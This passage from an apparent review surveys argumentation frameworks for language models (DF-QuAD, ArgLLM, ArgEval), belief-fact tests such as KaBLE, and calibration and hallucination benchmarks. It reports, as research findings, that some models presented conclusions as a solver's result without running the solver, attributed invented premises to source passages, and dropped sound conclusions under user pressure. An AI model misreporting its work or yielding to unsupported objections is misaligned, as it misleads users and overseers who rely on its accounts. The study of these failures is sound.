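*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested three small models on translating single sentences into standard logic. Between 66% and 74% of the translations matched the reference on three established benchmarks, but only 23% did on a set of long, difficult sentences. Larger models would probably do better. Asking a model to check the translations didn't solve the problem, because on the difficult set the best checker accepted 98.8% of correct formulas but rejected only half of those with a deliberate error.

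Clark and Katz instead use a handwritten English grammar to work out the possible meanings of a sentence, and accept a translation only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. When every statement in a problem passed this check, the final answer was always right. But in 30% to 75% of the problems, depending on the benchmark, at least one statement failed, so the problem went unanswered.

*Know Your Limits* (2026) reports further problems with legal texts. Models added assumptions that were not in the source, for example about harm. Some models also presented a conclusion as the solver's result without running the solver, so an explanation that cites the solver's proof would be false.

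### Seventeen full marks out of eighteen

Tudor and colleagues score Cyc, deep learning (which includes language models) and s(CASP) on the sixteen desiderata and the two they added. The last column gives the feature or application they cite for s(CASP). The VECSR program uses s(CASP) to plan household tasks in a simulated home.

| Desideratum | Cyc | Deep learning | s(CASP) | Basis for s(CASP)'s mark |
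|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Explanation | full | none | full | Justification trees |
| 2. Deduction | full | partial | full | Basic system |
| 3. Induction | partial | partial | full | Default rules, FOLD |
| 4. Analogy | partial | partial | partial | Basic system |
| 5. Abduction | full | none | full | Assumptions that the author permits |
| 6. Theory of mind | none | full | full | Chatbot |
| 7. Quantifier-fluency | none | none | full | Working backwards from a question |
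| 8. Modal-fluency | full | full | full | Logic of obligations |
| 9. Defeasibility | full | full | full | Default rules, FOLD |
| 10. Pro and con arguments | full | none | full | Multiple worlds |
| 11. Contexts | full | none | full | VECSR |
| 12. Meta-knowledge | none | none | full | Justification trees |
| 13. Explicit ethics | partial | none | full | Constraints |
| 14. Sufficient speed | none | partial | full | VECSR |
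| 15. Language and embodiment | none | full | full | Chatbot |
| 16. Broad and deep knowledge | none | partial | full | FOLD, chatbot, VECSR |
| 17. Inconsistency detection | partial | none | full | Constraints |
| 18. Multiple possible worlds | partial | none | full | Multiple worlds |

The three systems were not compared on a common test. Two of the five authors, Arias and Gupta, helped to create s(CASP), and they had no access to Cyc. The evidence for s(CASP) is mostly existing applications that have the relevant features, which shows that the features are possible but not how well they work.

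Some marks depend on a changed definition. Lenat and Marcus define quantifier-fluency as telling "every Swede has a king" from "every Swede has a mother". Tudor and colleagues define it as reasoning with missing information, and fail Cyc because its reasoning depends on what its knowledge base contains or implies. Cyc should pass under the original definition, since its language can express both sentences precisely. In the s(CASP) chatbots, the language model has to choose the right meaning when it translates. Clark and Katz's example, "Every student read a book", is ambiguous in this way because the students may or may not have read the same book.

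The modal-fluency requirement changes too. Lenat and Marcus wanted systems to handle nested beliefs and hopes. Tudor and colleagues' worked example is about obligations in a housing community that bans dogs but requires a warning sign if a dog is present. Their program correctly derives the obligation to post a sign when there is a dog, but the example contains no beliefs about beliefs.

The full mark for deep learning on defeasibility contradicts the paper's text, which says that language models "fold too easily" whenever a user objects. Dropping a sound conclusion under pressure is not defeasible reasoning, because an objection without evidence is not a defeater. The s(CASP) chatbots risk keeping false information, because when new information conflicts with what they have stored, they either discard it or ask the user to clarify. A medical program that discarded it could keep a false allergy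 entry despite a test that disproved it.

The mark for meta-knowledge is also generous. s(CASP) can distinguish what it proved from what it assumed, and a user can examine why a proof failed. But Lenat and Marcus also ask for the source of each fact and an accurate picture of the system's strengths and weaknesses, and the paper demonstrates neither. The table gives Cyc no credit for meta-knowledge, but according to the text, Cyc has this ability "in a limited capacity". s(CASP) also gets full marks for speed and broad knowledge, although the conclusion lists faster execution and a large store of common sense as future work.

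The two additions, inconsistency detection and multiple worlds, favour s(CASP) but add little to the list. Inconsistency detection means noticing, for example, that nobody can sit and stand at the same time. Lenat and Marcus already include contradictions under deduction, and multiple worlds overlap with contexts.

s(CASP) has a stronger case in narrow fields where people can write and check all the rules. Tudor and colleagues report that a Finnish company, Forsante, uses it in a guide to the drug clozapine, which has European certification as a medical device.

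s(CASP)'s full mark for pro and con arguments needs qualifying. It can show what supports an answer in one stable model, and a negated question can show what counts against it. But Lenat and Marcus also want a system to weigh the arguments where it can, and stable models have no weights. If Peter gets surgery in one model and a lens in another, s(CASP) has no basis for recommending either unless someone writes a rule for choosing.

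## Argumentative language models: computing an answer from reasons for and against

Researchers in computational argumentation, the study of how programs can evaluate conflicting arguments, have developed general methods for weighing reasons, which s(CASP) lacks. Some now combine these methods with language models. In one design, a language model writes and scores reasons for and against a claim, and a fixed formula turns the scores into an answer. The reasons therefore help produce the answer, unlike an explanation that a model writes after answering.

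### Arguments as points and attacks as arrows

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed representing a dispute as a diagram in which each argument is a point and each attack is an arrow. The diagram leaves out everything else, including the wording of the arguments and whether an attack rebuts, undermines or undercuts. A set of arguments defends an argument if it contains a reply to every attack on that argument.

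Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, set out how to calculate the grounded set, which is the most cautious choice of arguments to accept. For any set of arguments S, let Γ(S) contain every argument that S defends:

Γ(S) = {a : for every b that attacks a, some member of S attacks b}

The calculation starts with the empty set and applies Γ repeatedly until nothing changes. The penicillin case has three arguments:

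- R: penicillin clears this infection, so the patient should receive it.
- A: the record lists an allergy, so the patient should not receive it.
- T: the allergy test was negative, so the patient is not allergic.

A attacks R, and T attacks A.

1. The empty set contains no replies, so it defends only arguments that face no attack. T is the only one, which gives {T}.
2. {T} also defends R, because T attacks R's only attacker. This gives {T, R}.
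3. {T, R} defends nothing new, so the calculation stops. A stays out because nothing attacks T.

The program therefore recommends penicillin. Without the test, the grounded set would be {A}, and the program would not recommend it.

The arrow runs only from A to R because the designer judged that a serious danger outweighs an ordinary benefit. If R and A attacked each other and there were no test, every argument would face an attack and the grounded set would be empty. This matches Pollock's advice to withhold belief when opposing arguments are equally strong. Less cautious methods would return {R} and {A} as alternative sets, much as s(CASP) can produce two stable models.

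Because the diagram leaves out the content of the arguments, it would be the same if T were the clerk's discovery about the misfiled entry. The doctor would have to read the arguments to tell the two cases apart.

Han and colleagues used grounded sets to help a language model answer questions from conflicting web pages. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A CNET headline described a burn, but the article under it and a correction in TIME attributed the tear to vomiting. A second model rated the article's text as more credible than its headline (0.62 against 0.40), so the text attacked the headline and the headline fell outside the grounded set. The language model answered yes when given only the pages, but correctly answered no when also given the credibility ratings and the grounded set.

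Over a set of such questions, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.3%. The gain was small partly because, for 73% of the questions, the grounded set contained all the evidence and so didn't help the model choose. The language model also made the final decision and could have answered without using the grounded set, so the diagram doesn't necessarily explain the answer.

### Support and strength

In Dung's framework, an argument is either accepted or not. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework adds a second kind of arrow, for support. It also gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before considering the arguments for and against it. A formula then calculates each argument's final strength.

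The systems described here mostly use a formula from 2016 called DF-QuAD. It first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number. If their strengths are a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ, the combined attack is

vₐ = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ)

A single attacker keeps its own strength, and if there are no attackers the result is 0. The combined support, vₛ, works the same way. If v₀ is the base score, the final strength is

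v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ) if support is at least as strong as attack

v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ) if attack is stronger

The gap between support and attack determines how far an argument's score moves from its base score towards 1 or 0. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, one supporter of strength 0.8 and one attacker of strength 0.6. The gap is 0.2, so the score moves a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 1, which gives 0.6. If a user finds the supporting argument weak and lowers its strength to 0.3, the attack is stronger by 0.3, so the score moves three-tenths of the way from 0.5 to 0, which gives 0.35. A program that accepts claims above 0.5 would change its answer from true to false.

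Two supporters of strength 0.8 combine to 0.96, which is reasonable if they are independent. But if the second only rephrases the first, the formula counts the same reason twice, and the claim's strength in the example rises from 0.6 to 0.68.

### Asking a language model for both sides

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses the DF-QuAD formula to judge whether a claim is true. The program first prompts a language model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model may return no argument if it finds none convincing. A separate prompt then instructs the model to rate how compelling each argument is, from 0% to 100%, considering both whether the argument is true and how well it bears on the claim. The formula combines these scores, and the program labels the claim true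 if the result is above 0.5.

In a deeper version, the model also writes an argument for and against each of the first two arguments, so the graph has seven points, including the claim. The program can set the claim's base score to a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments affect the result, or to the model's reported confidence in the claim.

One example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. Mixtral, an open model from 2023, classified it as false both when asked directly and when asked to reason step by step. When it generated arguments for and against the claim, it gave 85% to a supporting argument that Kepler's works were once controversial, and 70% to an attacking argument that begins "Without access to precise historical records". The claim's final strength was 75%, so the program labelled it true.

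### Accuracy

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim contains common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical licensing exams. The table shows averages over the seven models they ran on all three sets. The argument rows are for the version with one argument on each side.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
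|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning first | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| Ask how confident the model is in the claim | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Arguments, with a neutral base score for the claim | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Arguments, with the model's confidence as the base score | 74% | 66% | 58% |

With the model's confidence as the base score, the method did about as well as asking directly. Freedman and colleagues conclude that it adds explanation and correction without losing accuracy. But this version did little better than asking the model for its confidence without generating any arguments. When the answer depended on the arguments alone, accuracy was about five percentage points or more below that of asking directly. A larger model, GPT-4o, showed the same pattern on the medical claims, scoring 85% when asked directly, 83% with arguments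 added to its own confidence, and 74% with arguments alone.

These models are now old, but the gap remains with a newer one. Han and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict the outcomes of debates, such as which side would win a US Supreme Court case or whether a reply would change somebody's mind. On 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six datasets, the model was right 74.4% of the time when asked directly and 75.6% with step-by-step reasoning. Freedman and colleagues' method, with a neutral base score, was right 65.7% of the time.

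Han and colleagues then designed a version for debates. The model wrote arguments from the viewpoint of each real speaker and scored each argument's truth separately from its relevance. The claim's base score came from a second model that specialises in choosing between fixed answers. This version reached 78.4%, only slightly above the 77.0% that the second model scored without any arguments. The arguments helped most when the second model's confidence was low. When its confidence was at least 80%, they corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

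In this experiment, accuracy fell to 75.1% when Han and colleagues replaced the formula with a language model that decided from the same arguments, scores and base score.

### Disputing an answer

Contestability means that people can dispute a system's answer and reliably correct the reasoning behind it. An ordinary chatbot doesn't guarantee this, since a user's objection may have any effect or none. Freedman and colleagues prove two such guarantees for DF-QuAD. First, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's strength, and raising the score of an argument on the other side never increases it. Second, the same holds for adding arguments. An argument that attacks an attacker counts as being on the claim's side.

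Both guarantees are only that the claim's strength never changes in the wrong direction, and it may not change at all. For example, if one supporter already has a strength of 1, adding a second makes no difference. Another formula, quadratic energy, satisfies stricter versions of both guarantees.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a website. For a claim such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", the website draws the graph of arguments. Users can change a score with a slider, add arguments or upload documents for the model to draw on. The website generates at most two layers of arguments, to avoid overloading users.

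These guarantees cover only the direction of a change, so a user can overturn a correct answer as easily as a wrong one. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that starts from the result a user wants and looks for changes that produce it. It calculates how sensitive the result is to the weight of each arrow, adjusts the weights a little and repeats. This makes sense for the paper's example of film recommendations, where the weights represent how much a viewer cares about acting or themes. For a factual claim, a user could apply the same procedure to justify whatever they already believed.

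One safeguard is to link every argument to the passage it came from, as the research agenda *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) recommends. A colleague could then check a disputed score against its source.

### Correcting many cases at once

On that website, a correction changes only one graph, so the doctor has to correct the model again if it makes the same mistake about the next patient. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this with ArgEval, a system that prepares general arguments in advance and reuses them.

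They tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model first read four clinical guidelines and listed possible treatments, of which the researchers kept nine. For each treatment, the model wrote arguments for and against, scored them, and stated when each applies. One argument against surgery, for example, applies if the tumour involves brain areas that control essential functions, or if the patient scores below 50 on a 100-point scale of everyday functioning. For a particular patient, the model only extracts the relevant facts from the case description. The program then removes the arguments that don't apply and runs the formula on the rest.

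The researchers generated 360 patients by combining different values for age, tumour location, everyday functioning, a genetic marker and sex. An oncologist helped write and review the rules that determined which treatments each patient should receive. In the version the researchers chose to correct, ArgEval's scores matched the rules for 80.1% of the patient-treatment pairs.

They then examined one patient for whom ArgEval had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. The arguments against high-dose radiotherapy correctly included the point that a lower dose usually suits elderly patients, but the arguments in favour outweighed them. The researchers adjusted the scores until the treatment fell just below 0.5. ArgEval had also not identified a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, as meeting its conditions against surgery, so they clarified the descriptions of two of the facts it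 extracts. These changes raised the match rate over all the patients to 87.8%.

The experiment shows that one correction can spread to many cases, though a mistaken correction would spread just as widely. It was also an easy test. The researchers knew the right answers, chose a version with room for improvement, and measured the gain on a set that included the patient they had corrected. The same language model also matched 87.8% of the labels when they gave it the guidelines and simply asked it to rate each treatment. All the versions of ArgEval they tried matched between 44% and 88%.

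Another advantage of ArgEval for explanation is that its scores exist before the program receives any patient data, so a patient's name or sex cannot influence them. Such details could still affect how the language model extracts the medical facts, but a doctor can check those facts against the patient's record.

### Whether the explanation is faithful

Freedman and colleagues describe their explanations as faithful, and they are in the sense that anyone can apply the formula to the graph and get the same answer. Anyone can also delete an argument and recalculate. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically to find which arguments were decisive. In the earlier example, with support of 0.8 and attack of 0.6, deleting the support gives 0.2 and deleting the attack gives 0.9, so the program classified the claim as true only because of the supporting argument.

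But the scores come from a language model, and the graph doesn't explain why the supporting argument should get 0.8 and not 0.4. The scoring prompt also includes the claim, so the model may rate an argument highly because it already classes the claim as true. It could also write a good argument for the side it is biased towards and a poor one for the other. The scores would then reflect a judgement the model had reached in some other way, even though the arguments appeared to decide the answer.

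In the Kepler example, a neutral base score of 0.5 with support of 0.85 and attack of 0.70 would give 0.575. For DF-QuAD to produce the reported 0.75, the base score must have been about 0.71, so most of the rise from 0.5 came from the model's unexplained confidence in the claim. The attacking argument's score is also odd, because a lack of precise records is a weak reason to think that Spain never banned the books.

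Other tests also give reason to doubt the scores. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) collects 46 tasks about arguments, such as finding premises, identifying which side an argument is on and judging its quality. Of the eleven models tested, GPT-4.1 did best overall. It scored 0.66 out of 1 on tasks about an argument's perspective but only 0.48 on judging quality. Larger models were only slightly better at judging quality than smaller ones, and in some families slightly worse.

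These results don't directly measure the scores that DF-QuAD needs. People often disagree about what makes an argument good, and a badly written argument can still be strong evidence. The models in the benchmark are also older than today's best ones. Freedman and colleagues argue that a fairer test is whether the scores lead to correct verdicts, but by that test the arguments contributed little on their own.

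*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026), a later version, trains the model to give better scores. During training, a program uses the formula to compute the claim's strength, compares it with the correct answer, and adjusts the scoring model to reduce the error. A similar process rewards the model that writes the arguments. The training can also penalise the scoring model for giving different scores to paraphrases of the same argument. On two datasets, the trained system beat earlier argumentative methods and was competitive with models that answer directly.

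Better verdicts do not establish faithfulness, though. Since the scoring model is given the claim, training could teach it to recognise true claims and give high scores to arguments that support them, regardless of their content. Researchers could check this by replacing a good argument with an irrelevant one and seeing whether the score falls.

The trained system can also answer "uncertain" when the claim's strength is near the middle. With a neutral base score, a claim ends at 0.5 whether support and attack are both 0.9 or both 0.1. The first case has strong reasons on each side, while the second has hardly any evidence. A doctor would respond differently to these two cases, and could distinguish them by looking at the graph but not from the verdict alone.

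Using several models reduces the dependence on any one model's scores. *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) combines the arguments of two or three agents to predict events. This sometimes improved accuracy, especially with three agents, but the combined graph still contains scores that nobody can trace to reasons.

### Repairing an explanation when the evidence changes

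Dung's framework can also be applied to explanations that a language model has already written. *ARGUS* (Xiao and Li, 2026) turns a model's self-explanation into a graph of arguments and attacks, and checks whether its main argument is accepted under the grounded set or a less cautious alternative. When new evidence upsets the explanation, ARGUS finds a minimal set of edits that restores the main argument's desired status. The edits satisfy adapted versions of the AGM principles, which describe how to change beliefs while losing as little as possible.

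Deciding whether a repair is possible takes a manageable amount of computation with the cautious method, the grounded set, but is a much harder problem with the alternatives, for which no efficient general method is known. On two sets of questions and factual claims, ARGUS improved on the best rival argumentation method by 10.3% in faithfulness and 14.5% in contestability. These are relative gains, so a 10.3% improvement would raise a faithfulness score of 0.50 to only about 0.55.

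A repaired explanation can be consistent without being true. Suppose a model recommends penicillin because of a brand name in the question, but writes that the allergy test was negative. If the laboratory then reports that it mixed up the samples, ARGUS could look for the smallest change that makes the recommendation acceptable again. The explanation would be more coherent, but it still wouldn't mention the brand name. Somebody also has to specify whether the recommendation should end up accepted or rejected. For the patient, the right response to the laboratory's report is probably to withdraw the recommendation and repeat the test.

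### Whether seeing both sides helps people decide

These systems are built on the assumption that people benefit from seeing reasons on both sides. Under a proposal called Evaluative AI, a program would show the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. People would then have to weigh the evidence themselves and might be less inclined to accept a wrong answer.

The evaluations of these argument systems measured accuracy, computation and formal properties, but not the decisions of people using them. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations next, and Dejl and colleagues suggest user studies of ArgEval. Vasileiou and colleagues treat the main questions as open, including whether people working with such a system make fewer errors than people or programs working alone. Reading and correcting the arguments may also take longer than doing the work unaided.

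Ye and Johnson's experiment with auditors does not answer these questions, because it measured only acceptance. A better experiment would show one group only a recommendation, another only the arguments, and a third both, and would include cases where the model is wrong. The third group is needed because the argumentative systems show a recommendation alongside the reasons, and people might read the recommendation and skip the arguments.

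## Testing whether models separate belief from fact and know what they do not know

Cyc, s(CASP) and the argumentative systems are designed to keep contexts apart or weigh arguments. An ordinary language model has no separate component for contexts or for knowledge about its own knowledge, so researchers look for these properties in its answers. If a user states a false belief and then asks what they believe, researchers can check whether the answer is right without knowing how the model reached it. They can also compare a model's confidence with how often it is correct.

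### "Do I believe that?"

A person's beliefs form a context much like those in Cyc, since a statement can be true within them and false outside. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a test of whether models distinguish belief from fact. KaBLE has 13,000 questions across 13 tasks, and a larger study using it appeared in a journal in 2025.

One of its false statements is that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. (The pope was Urban II, and the rulers were Muslim.) In the first-person task, the user writes "I believe that" followed by the statement, then asks "Do I believe that" followed by the same statement. The options are yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer is yes, because the question is about what the user believes, not whether the statement is true. A third-person item attributes the belief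 to someone else, such as Mary, and the question is whether Mary believes it.

The journal study covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's press release about it, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. When the belief was somebody else's, falsehood reduced accuracy by only 1.6% in the newer models and 15.5% in the older ones. The newer models therefore had trouble mainly with the user's own false beliefs.

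In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, who led the research, gives the example of a user who believes that people use only 10% of their brains. When asked what fraction of their brains the user believes people use, ChatGPT explained that the idea is a myth. This is true, but a tutor or doctor has to recognise that someone holds a misconception before correcting it.

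In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave the first-person task to ten models with publicly available weights. The last column shows the results when they added a reminder that the job was "not fact checking".

| Model | True beliefs acknowledged | False beliefs acknowledged | Gap in points | False beliefs, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 16 | 66% |
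| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 35 | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 7 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 79% | 17 | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 91% | 8 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 3 | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85% | 28% | 57 | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 57 | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 14 | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 61 | 96% |

The reminder removed most of the problem, which suggests that the models could do the task but were often judging whether the statement was true instead. Their reasoning text is consistent with this. When the models checked the facts in their reasoning, they acknowledged only 25.1% of false beliefs, compared with 75.8% when they did not. Instructing them to check the facts also made the results worse.

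The gap also depended on how the belief was worded. Averaged over the ten models, it was 28 points for "I believe", 50 for "I vaguely remember" and −14 for "I seriously doubt". The reversal makes sense if the models were judging whether the user was right, because it is correct to doubt a false statement.

A low score on KaBLE is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot represent beliefs, although it still shows that the model failed to answer plain questions. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models, so their results don't show how today's strongest systems would perform.

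*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) avoids the confusion with a simpler design. A short text states what colour somebody believes an object to be and what colour it really is, and the model has to report one or the other. The model learned nothing about this object in training, so it can't rely on outside facts about it. When the question doesn't specify which colour to report, the model defaults to the true one.

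### Documents that contradict what a model learned

A document supplied by the user may also contradict what the model learned in training. The document may be newer than the training data, in which case the model should withdraw its old answer, or it may contain a mistake. If the model can't tell whether the document or its training is right, it can still point out the conflict.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested how five models respond when a document contradicts an answer they know. They used 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, a language model wrote a convincing document in favour of a wrong answer. When the five models were given this document and answered again, they usually switched to its answer. Across these questions and two older sets, only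 about a third of responses mentioned the conflict.

Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning text than in their answers. Chat programs often hide the reasoning text, so many users would never learn of the conflict.

Luo and colleagues then put the documents into realistic requests, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often. Only these two became less willing to comply when the stakes were high. Across all five models, nearly all responses flagged the conflict when the documents were least plausible, but only about 25% did when they were most plausible, which is also when users are least likely to catch the errors themselves.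 The models occasionally reported a conflict with documents that supported the correct answer, although those documents may have contained other errors.

Whether following the document is a mistake depends on the request. If a user asks for a summary, the model should report the document's claims even if they are false, preferably with a warning. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that conflicts between a document and a model's learned knowledge had little effect on tasks that needed little of that knowledge but seriously reduced performance on tasks that relied on it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that in that study, GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that relied on learned knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a highly plausible document contradicted that knowledge.

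### Dates and fiction

Sometimes both sources are right, but about different times. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked models about 18 recurring facts, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models, which had learned only to continue text, gave the answer that was current at the end of their training data for 4% of prompts, and an answer that had been correct earlier for 81%.

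Stating the date can help a model choose a current fact over an outdated one. In *ViAdminShift* (2026), four base models sometimes preferred a former office-holder to the current one. Adding one line with the date led them to prefer the current one in 61% to 81% of those cases. The models had learned the newer fact but did not select it without the date.

An irrelevant date can also mislead a model. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page. In one example, the ice hockey player Jordan Harris is with the Columbus Blue Jackets in a version from August 2024 and with the Boston Bruins in one from July 2025. The question is which team Harris plays for on 16 July 2025. Each version also carries a download date, which has no bearing on the correct answer.

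The researchers labelled one version as downloaded on 16 July and the other on 17 July, then swapped the dates. On 595 pages, five open-weight models were 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points less accurate when the older version had the date in the question. On a smaller set of pages, the loss was about as large even after telling the models not to choose by download date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects. The weaker models had confused the date a document was obtained with the time its contents were true.

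Tests involving fiction have mostly checked whether a model can identify it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) pairs each fictional thing with a real counterpart, such as a fictional mineral with a real one, and compares the probabilities the model gives to each being real. After further training, the models' average probability for the real things was still between 0.946 and 0.963. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classes statements about invented cities and medicines as neither true nor false in the real world. Neither paper tests whether a model can reason inside a story without carrying its conclusions into real life, which was the purpose of Cyc's contexts.

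### Where a claim came from

A model can misreport where a claim came from even when it has the source. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) added invented premises to questions about a passage, such as that the Normans recorded 24 charters a year. Some answers introduced this figure with "The passage states", although it appeared only in the question. Luo and colleagues found that the more formal a document was, the less clearly the models separated its claims from their own additions.

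Citations should make such errors easier to find, but only if the cited page supports the claim. In 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang checked four search engines that wrote answers with citations. About 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Those systems are long out of date, so the figures are useful only as a historical baseline.

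A page that supports a model's claim may not be the source of that claim, since the model could have found the page afterwards.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

Meta-knowledge also includes knowing how likely one's answers are to be right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The second group is perfectly calibrated, because 24 is 60% of 40. In the first group only 75% are right, so the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages these gaps according to the size of each group:

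0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09

According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that language models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be correct. But Freedman and Toni found in 2025 that the probabilities models report do not satisfy the basic axioms of probability, which require, for example, that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1.

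Later training can also make a model less well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's graphs of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training on text, but less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred answers.

In December 2025, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* tested models on 300 questions from a prediction market. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Every model except Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than a forecaster who gave each event a 40% chance, the rate at which such events happened. Newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

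### Why grading can reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors partly to the initial training. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays before any further training. Later training could teach it to reply "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this because they award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for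 "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *c*, the expected score for answering is

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The average score for answering is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% likely to be right should abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. At 80% it should answer, for an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9.

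Stating the threshold matters because no single abstention policy suits every penalty. To do well at several thresholds, a model has to adjust how often it abstains. A researcher can check this without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

The mathematics shows that ordinary grading rewards guessing, but not how much of the problem in real models comes from this incentive. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new rule to find out.

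### Wrong answers and abstentions in 2026

Some tests already penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of difficult factual questions, scored mainly by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each error therefore subtracts one point, as in Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported when the test launched that even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

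Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' latest *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results with 79% right and a net score of 67, which implies it got about 12% wrong. The table compares it with GPT-5.5, from earlier Artificial Analysis results, and Claude Fable 5.1, from a later set.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong answers as a share of everything not fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
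| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

The newest model makes about a third as many errors as GPT-5.5, mainly because it knows more. If it had given wrong answers to 86% of the questions it did not get right, as GPT-5.5 did, its error rate would still have fallen to about 18%. The comparison is rough because the questions have changed, and it probably understates the improvement because the new version leaves out some that had become too easy.

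When Claude Fable 5.2 lacks the full answer, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time. With a penalty of 3 points per error, it would score 43 and GPT-5.5 would score −54, although a model told about the higher penalty should abstain more.

Artificial Analysis calls the last column the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate in the latest results, 4%, so it almost always declines to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. But a low rate is not enough. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and in the results that included Claude Fable 5.1, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A test of meta-knowledge also has to count the questions that a model could have answered but declined.

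### Calibration without looking inward

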